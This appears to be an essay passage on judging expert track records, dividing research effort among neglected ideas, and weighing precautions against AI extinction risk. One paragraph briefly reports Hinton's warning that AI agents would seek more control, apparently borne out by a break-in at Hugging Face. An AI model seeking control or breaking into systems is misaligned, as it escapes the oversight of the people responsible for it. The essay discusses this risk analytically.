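A track record needs to contain many predictions to help a listener tell good judgement from luck. Suppose a good judge is right 80% of the time on yes-or-no questions, and a guesser is right half the time. A listener who starts out thinking a person is equally likely to be either should be about 62% confident that the person is the good judge after one right answer, and about 87% confident after eight right answers out of ten.

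Forecasters who give probabilities can also be scored. A common method takes the difference between the forecast and what happened, counting an event as 1 and its absence as 0, and squares it:

score = (forecast − outcome)²

Lower scores are better. A forecast of 10% for something that doesn't happen scores 0.01, and a forecast of 90% scores 0.81. One score is little evidence of how good a forecaster is, but over a hundred forecasts it becomes clear whether events they call 10% likely happen about one time in ten.

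Hinton, Bengio and LeCun all predicted that neural networks would succeed, but because they made the same prediction, it counts roughly once in a track record. It was hard to get right, so it is stronger evidence of good judgement than an ordinary correct guess. If a good judge had a 40% chance of backing neural networks and an ordinary researcher had a 10% chance, the good judge was four times as likely to back them. That would be considerable evidence if someone had picked the three before the result was known. But people look at their judgement only because neural networks won, which makes the evidence much weaker.

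It also matters whether predictions were recorded beforehand, because people remember their successes better than their failures, and a belief without a date can be counted as right even if it takes forty years to come true. Hinton's papers clearly show that he believed in neural networks, but he also recalls thinking in the mid-1980s that he and his colleagues had solved everything, which a full record would have to count as a miss. Moravec did better on this test because he published a price and a decade, though his forecast was about hardware. Of Hinton's dated forecasts, the one about radiologists was wrong about jobs, and he has abandoned the one about 2070.

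Finally, a track record is a better guide when the old questions resemble the new one. Having been right about whether neural networks could recognise photographs is little help in predicting whether AI will escape human control and kill everyone. Researchers could test the first question, but the second depends on how people and institutions behave and can't be tested repeatedly.

Some of Hinton's later statements are much more relevant. In early 2025 he warned that AI agents would seek more control, and the break-in at Hugging Face partly bore this out. The warning can't be scored properly as a forecast because he gave no probability or date, but he made it publicly before the event and it concerned the behaviour of AI systems. It should add more to his credibility on AI risk than anything that happened at NIPS.

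His prediction that there will be an AI disaster on the scale of Chernobyl by the end of 2027 will be easier to check. He was still giving this warning in late November, when he spoke to Kennedy (2026) for *‘Godfather’ of artificial intelligence warns an AI ‘Chernobyl’ is coming*. If 2027 ends without such a disaster, people should trust his dates less. If one does happen, they should trust him more about how AI systems get out of control, though it would still not be evidence that one could wipe out humanity. LeCun and Huang could give their own probabilities for the same event now, so that their forecasts could be compared with his.

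## What is a neglected idea owed: belief, funding or precaution?

Funders have to decide whether to back LeCun's world models before everyone agrees on whether they will work, and governments have to decide what to do about extinction risk while Hinton and Huang still disagree about it. The history of neural networks' exclusion is more useful for these decisions than for working out who is right, because it shows that a field can do too little work on an idea even when it has some good reasons to doubt it.

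### Accepting an idea and pursuing it

The philosopher Larry Laudan drew the distinction between acceptance and pursuit in *Progress and Its Problems* (1977). He judged research traditions, meaning families of theories with shared assumptions and methods, by the problems they solve. He thought scientists should accept the tradition that has solved problems most effectively so far, but that they could also rationally pursue one that is progressing faster than its rivals. *Some Remarks on Laudan's Theory of Scientific Rationality* (von Eckardt, 1990) summarises this rule. Suppose an old approach has solved 90 problems and solves one more each year, while a new one has solved 20 and solves five more each year. A scientist can accept the old approach and work on the new one without contradicting herself.

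Similarly, for most of the nineteenth century, many chemists developed John Dalton's atomic theory and used it in their research but were reluctant or unwilling to accept it, as Whitt recounts in *Theory Pursuit*.

Lichtenstein (2021) warns in *(Mis)Understanding Scientific Disagreement* that the phrase "theory choice" blurs the judgement of which method has done best with the judgement of which deserves more work. Two researchers may seem to contradict each other when one is making the first judgement and the other is making the second. Allen Newell didn't believe in neural networks but wanted somebody at his university to work on them. Daphne Koller, if Biewald remembered her remark correctly, accepted that neural networks were the best handwriting systems but thought researchers shouldn't focus on them.

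The history of neural networks is a much better argument for pursuing neglected ideas than for accepting them. The evidence in 2000 justified doing more work on neural networks, though not believing that they would dominate the field. Students who were afraid of rejection did not do that work.

Laudan's rule that scientists should pursue the tradition progressing fastest doesn't help much with deciding how many people should work on an idea. Von Eckardt criticised the rule with the dispute over cognitive science in mind, but a simpler problem is that if every scientist follows it, they all pursue the same tradition. On the MNIST digits, SVMs took the lead in 2002 and neural networks took it back in 2003, so everyone in a field that judged progress by MNIST results might have switched traditions twice in two years.

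### How a field should divide its researchers

What is best for a field can differ from what seems reasonable to each member. If everyone works on the method most likely to succeed, nobody tries the others, so a field may do better if a minority sticks with a theory that has less than half of the support. The historian of science Thomas Kuhn raised this problem, and Kitcher (1990) later modeled it mathematically in *Division of Cognitive Labor*.

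A model of this kind starts with the chance that each method is the workable one. It then needs a formula for how a method's chance of success grows as more people work on it. The best division of labour is the one with the highest total chance of success.

Suppose there are 100 researchers and two methods, exactly one of which can work. Method A has a 90% chance of being that one and method B has 10%. Each researcher on the workable method has a 3% chance of finding the solution, independently of the others, so the chance that all n of them fail is 0.97^n. With a people on A and b people on B:

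chance of success = 0.9 × (1 − 0.97^a) + 0.1 × (1 − 0.97^b)

| Researchers on A | Researchers on B | Success through A | Success through B | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0 | 85.7% | 0% | 85.7% |
| 95 | 5 | 85.0% | 1.4% | 86.4% |
| 86 | 14 | 83.4% | 3.5% | 86.9% |
| 70 | 30 | 79.3% | 6.0% | 85.3% |
| 50 | 50 | 70.4% | 7.8% | 78.2% |

The best split puts 14 people on B, even though B is probably a dead end. The hundredth person on A adds only 0.13 percentage points to the field's chance of success, because 99 others already work on it, while the first person on B adds 0.3. The best split improves the field's chance by only 1.2 points over ignoring B, but it requires no new hires. An equal split would be much worse than ignoring B.

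The number of people who should work on B depends heavily on how likely B is to work. In a field of 100, B should get 27 people if its chance is 20%, two if it is 5%, and none if it is below about 4.5%. Most dismissed ideas are wrong, and in the first illustration of base rates such an idea had only about a 1% chance of being sound, so a field of 100 should assign nobody to it. At exactly 1%, a field would need 152 people before it was worth moving one of them to B.

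The formula also assumes that nobody switches methods. If all 100 people tried A and failed, the chance that B was the workable method would rise from 10% to about 70%, and they could all switch to B. Starting B early matters more if a late start would be slow, for example because nobody still knew how to use it.

Somebody still has to persuade 14 people to accept the worse odds. Kitcher argued that ambition can help, because people on a less crowded method share the credit with fewer colleagues if it succeeds. The philosopher Michael Strevens argued in 2003 that science's custom of giving all the credit to the first discoverer encourages a good division of labour. But ambition isn't enough in this example. If the 100 people on A are equally likely to get the credit, each has a 0.86% chance of it, while a lone researcher on B has only a 0.3% chance. A selfish researcher would not try B until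 about 300 people were working on A.

Ryan Muldoon and Michael Weisberg criticised both Kitcher's and Strevens's models as too fragile. According to Weisberg's University of Pennsylvania project page, *Division of Cognitive Labor*, slightly weaker versions of two key assumptions produce qualitatively different behaviour. In these models, every scientist knows how many people are working on each project and how each project's chance of success depends on that number. In the example, B is the more useful choice only for someone who knows that at least 73 people are already working on A. If each researcher knows what only 20 colleagues are doing, all 100 will choose A, even if they care only about the field's success.

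Weisberg and Muldoon proposed a different model, in which research approaches are points on a landscape and a point's height represents how much that approach would yield. Scientists learn the landscape by exploring it, and Weisberg and Muldoon thought a field would benefit from explorers who avoid approaches that others have tried. But Alexander, Himmelreich and Thompson (2015), in *Epistemic landscapes, optimal search and the division of cognitive labor*, identified errors in this work. They argued that looking for novelty need not be the best strategy, and that the landscape model had not established a case for dividing labour. This criticism doesn't affect the allocation example, which assigns people to B because B has a 10% chance of working, not because it is unusual.

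### Giving up too early

A field can also lose a good method because its members share their results too fully. The philosopher Kevin Zollman showed this with computer simulations of scientists choosing between two treatments, one of which is slightly better, though they don't know which. Each scientist uses the treatment that looks better, counts how many patients recover, and updates their opinion based on these results and those of the colleagues they hear from. Communities in which everyone hears all the results tend to agree sooner, but they are also more likely to settle on the worse treatment. When the better treatment has an unlucky run, everyone hears about it and drops the treatment, so nobody collects the data that would correct the mistake.

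A simplified example with invented numbers shows how this can happen. Suppose a new treatment cures 60% of patients and the old one cures 50%. Four groups each try the new treatment on ten patients, and will drop it if it cures fewer than half of the patients whose results they see. If they pool their 40 results, there is about a 7% chance that they all drop it. If each group looks only at its own ten patients, it has a 17% chance of dropping the treatment, but the chance that all four do is less than 0.1%. Pooling improves each group's judgement but makes it more likely that nobody is left to discover the mistake.

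Zollman's historical example is research on the cause of stomach ulcers. A 1954 study of more than 1,000 patients found no bacteria in their stomachs, and most researchers gave up the idea that bacteria were responsible. Barry Marshall and Robin Warren revived it in the 1980s and won a Nobel Prize. But *In Epistemic Networks, Is Less Really More?* (Rosenstock, Bruner and O'Connor, 2017) found that restricting communication helps only when the problem is hard, for instance because the two treatments are almost equally good or the scientists have little data.

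Something similar may have happened to neural networks before 2012, although opinions about them seem to have spread more widely than data. Pascal Fua heard as a doctoral student that neural networks did not work. If he had heard about particular failed experiments instead, he could have asked how large the networks were and how long they had run.

### The Canadian programme of 2004

The Canadian Institute for Advanced Research (CIFAR) took roughly the approach recommended in the allocation example. In 2004, according to CIFAR (2024), it accepted a proposal from Hinton, Bengio, David Fleet and others for a new programme called Neural Computation and Adaptive Perception.

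The programme was small. It received about $10 million over ten years, presumably in Canadian dollars, and most of the money was public. LeCun's company AMI raised more than a hundred times that in its first funding round. At $1 million a year, the programme could have paid for about ten full-time researchers at $100,000 each. It probably supported more than that, because CIFAR's programmes bring together researchers who already have salaries elsewhere.

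Microsoft employed Simard and his colleagues when they published their MNIST record in 2003, and universities employed Hinton and Bengio. Admirers of CIFAR have therefore exaggerated in calling it practically the only organisation that supported neural networks at the time.

CIFAR normally funds a programme for five years and renews most of them at least once, according to Research Money's *CIFAR adds four new programs to portfolio of international research teams*. *Learning in Machines & Brains*, CIFAR's page for the programme under its present name, dates the first renewal to 2008, a year before the speech recognition results and four years before those on ImageNet. CIFAR therefore renewed the programme before its success was obvious to outsiders, but since it renews most programmes, the renewal is little evidence that its assessors saw something others had missed.

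Research Money calls the neural network programme CIFAR's most notable success. A funder that backs many unlikely ideas should expect a few great successes and a lot of disappointments. To judge whether CIFAR chooses well, someone would have to count the disappointments too.

It is also uncertain how much the programme sped up the return of neural networks. Pre-training, the best-known idea its members promoted in those early years, turned out to be unnecessary for recognising images, and the graphics processors and labelled photographs used in 2012 came from outside the programme. Its main contribution may have been to keep people working on neural networks until these were available, which would still have been a good use of $1 million a year.

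### Why a warning differs from a method

CIFAR would have lost only a modest sum if neural networks had failed, and few people would have noticed. Their success was visible to anyone in the error rates. Usually, trying a neglected method has a similarly limited cost, and the people who believe in the method do most of the work.

Acting on a neglected warning can require much greater sacrifices. People who want to slow AI development are asking everyone, including those who think the danger is imaginary, to wait longer for whatever benefits it would bring. Proof that AI can cause human extinction would also come too late to be useful. If precautions work, no disaster happens, so nobody can easily tell whether the precautions were necessary.

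But people can investigate a warning before they decide whether to act on it, and this takes about the same resources as trying out a method. Bengio told Robert Wiblin that even a 1% chance of something going "really, really bad" was unacceptable to him. He concluded that researchers should explore every promising way to solve the technical problems and try several approaches at once. Kitcher recommended this kind of division of labour, and it would burden other people much less than the pause in development that Bengio has also supported.

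### The argument from stakes

Some precautions can't wait until the research is finished. Hinton argues for these with his comparison to a bus that has a 10% chance of crashing. According to Ajker Patrika's report of the interview, he added that people may not know exactly how serious the risk is but can be sure it is serious. Geo News reports that he worries about even a fairly small chance of extinction because nobody could reverse it.

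Huang's complaint that the 10% is unscientific doesn't do much damage to this argument, because few people would board the bus at 5% or 1% either. But everyone boards buses that have some tiny chance of crashing, so the argument does need the probability to be above some level. A simple rule gives that level. A precaution is worth taking if:

chance of disaster × share of that chance the precaution removes × size of the loss > cost of the precaution

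Suppose a disaster would cause a loss of 1,000 units, and a precaution that costs 5 units would remove a fifth of the risk. If the chance of disaster is 10%, the precaution is worth 20 units and people should take it. At 1% it is worth only 2 units and they shouldn't. Its value equals its cost at 2.5%. Using the exclusion story to argue that experts underestimate a danger could change this decision only if the estimated probability was already fairly close to 2.5%.

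The bus comparison leaves out most of the right-hand side of the rule. A passenger who refuses to board loses little and can take the next bus. Slowing AI could cost a great deal, and people disagree about how much safer it would make anyone. One company or country also can't make everyone else slow down. Someone can therefore accept Hinton's 10% and still reject a particular precaution because it would be expensive or useless.

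Hinton also makes a simpler argument for caution that doesn't use a number. According to NDTV Profit's *'10% Doesn't Seem Unreasonable'* (2026), he told the BBC that nobody has ever created beings that may soon be smarter than people and that nobody knows what will happen, so "We should obviously be cautious". This is a good reason to investigate before going ahead, but a government can't work out from it how much to spend or what to forbid.

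Neither argument requires experts to be wrong. The median AI researcher in the latest AI Impacts survey put the chance of a permanent disaster at 10%, so someone who trusts the field can make the same argument from stakes as Hinton.

Critics object that this reasoning would oblige people to heed every alarming claim. If the possible loss is large enough, even a one-in-a-billion chance of it seems to justify almost any sacrifice. Yudkowsky named this problem "Pascal's mugging". In his example, a stranger demands five dollars and threatens to harm an unimaginable number of people if he doesn't get it. The threat is almost certainly empty, but he can always offset its low probability by threatening more people.

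The usual reply is that the probability of disaster and the burden of the precaution still matter. If the chance of disaster in the example above were one in a million, the precaution would be worth 0.0002 units, so people should take it only if it imposed almost no burden. A claim with no evidence is also no better supported than its opposite. The stranger might just as well harm those people because he got the money.

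This reply works if the loss has some limit. Some people count everyone who might ever live among the victims of extinction, which can make the loss so large that hardly any probability is small enough to ignore. They have to decide how far to trust a calculation that multiplies an enormous loss by a tiny, guessed probability. The case for precautions against AI doesn't have to depend on such a calculation, because many people who study AI put the chance of disaster at several per cent or more.

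### Fear for reputation

Nobody can estimate a danger's probability well until somebody has studied it. But in *Risk and Scientific Reputation*, the philosopher Huw Price, who co-founded the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk at Cambridge, argues that scientists often neglect unlikely but important possibilities for a bad reason, fear of what colleagues will think. He calls this a reputation trap. Respected scientists avoid an idea because it is disreputable, so only people whose results nobody trusts study it, and it stays disreputable.

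Price's main example is cold fusion. In 1989 two chemists announced that a tabletop device was producing more heat than any chemical reaction could explain, and said the cause was nuclear fusion. Many other laboratories failed to get the same result, and the subject soon became a joke. Price argues that a cheap, clean source of energy would be so valuable that scientists should investigate even a small chance of finding one.

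Google spent about $10 million investigating cold fusion, roughly what CIFAR spent on neural networks in ten years. Its team of some 30 researchers reported in *Nature* in 2019 that they had found no evidence of cold fusion. This doesn't refute Price, since he was arguing that somebody should look, and the investigation gave people who reject cold fusion better grounds than ridicule.

Price thinks the trap is most dangerous for warnings, because dismissing a real catastrophe does far more harm than investigating a false alarm. His account may explain why few AI experts had studied the risk of extinction around 2007, when people told Scott Alexander that no serious expert was worried. But it fits 2026 poorly, when Turing Award winners and the chief scientists of AI companies put their names to papers on the subject.

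Concern for reputation is also useful, because scientists who investigated every strange claim would have little time for anything else. Anyone who wants scientists to take more risks with their reputations needs some way to identify the neglected ideas that are worth the risk.

### Tests for a neglected idea

Philosophers have proposed several criteria for which ideas deserve pursuit. The paper *Rationally warranted promise* lists the rate at which an idea solves problems (Laudan's criterion), its fertility in producing empirical results, and the chance that its parts will eventually fit together. An outsider may find it easier to ask four practical questions, which partly overlap with these criteria.

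One consideration is whether supporters can explain how the idea is supposed to work. Hinton told WBUR that the basic problem with neural networks was how to decide whether to strengthen or weaken each connection. Researchers in 2000 had a clear answer in backpropagation, which calculates this. They did not have a good explanation of why training so seldom got badly stuck, or why networks with far too many connections still learned something general.

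If the idea has failed before, its supporters should also be able to explain why, preferably by pointing to a temporary obstacle. Hinton has since said that neural networks did poorly in the 1980s only because computers were too slow and data sets too small, but that saying so then would not have convinced anyone. People would have been right to hesitate, because supporters of any failing idea can blame a lack of resources. The explanation is more credible if the missing resource is likely to arrive whether or not anyone backs the idea. By 2000 computers had been getting cheaper for decades, for reasons that had nothing to do with neural networks.

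The most informative question about a neglected idea is whether its small results improve with more resources. On the MNIST digits, neural networks improved as researchers trained them with more computation and a larger number of distorted images, though better training methods also helped. Some of this evidence came after 2000, and even believers were slow to see how far the trend might go. Hinton told MIT Technology Review that it had "taken a long time to sink in" that the method must run at a huge scale to be good.

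Neural networks do worst on the remaining question of what result would count against the idea. CIFAR quotes Hinton's earlier prediction that "sooner or later" research on learning in neural networks would discover the methods evolution had found, and that many new applications would then become feasible. Because he gave no date, no experiment could refute the prediction. He could have predicted how much the error rate would fall if a network got ten times as much data and computation, and CIFAR could have checked this before it renewed the programme.

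These answers would have justified assigning some researchers to neural networks in 2000. But the questions were chosen partly with hindsight, and it is easy to design a test that a known success would pass, so it helps to try them on an idea that disappointed. In 1984 Douglas Lenat began Cyc, a project to give a computer common sense by writing it down as logical rules. He could explain how it would work, and he argued that earlier programs had failed because they contained too little knowledge about the world. His team added millions of rules over the following decades, but Cyc never came close to general intelligence. A funder who asked only about the mechanism and past failures would probably have backed it in 1984, and that would have been a reasonable bet. To know when to stop, the funder would also have needed Lenat to say in advance how much Cyc should improve with each million rules.
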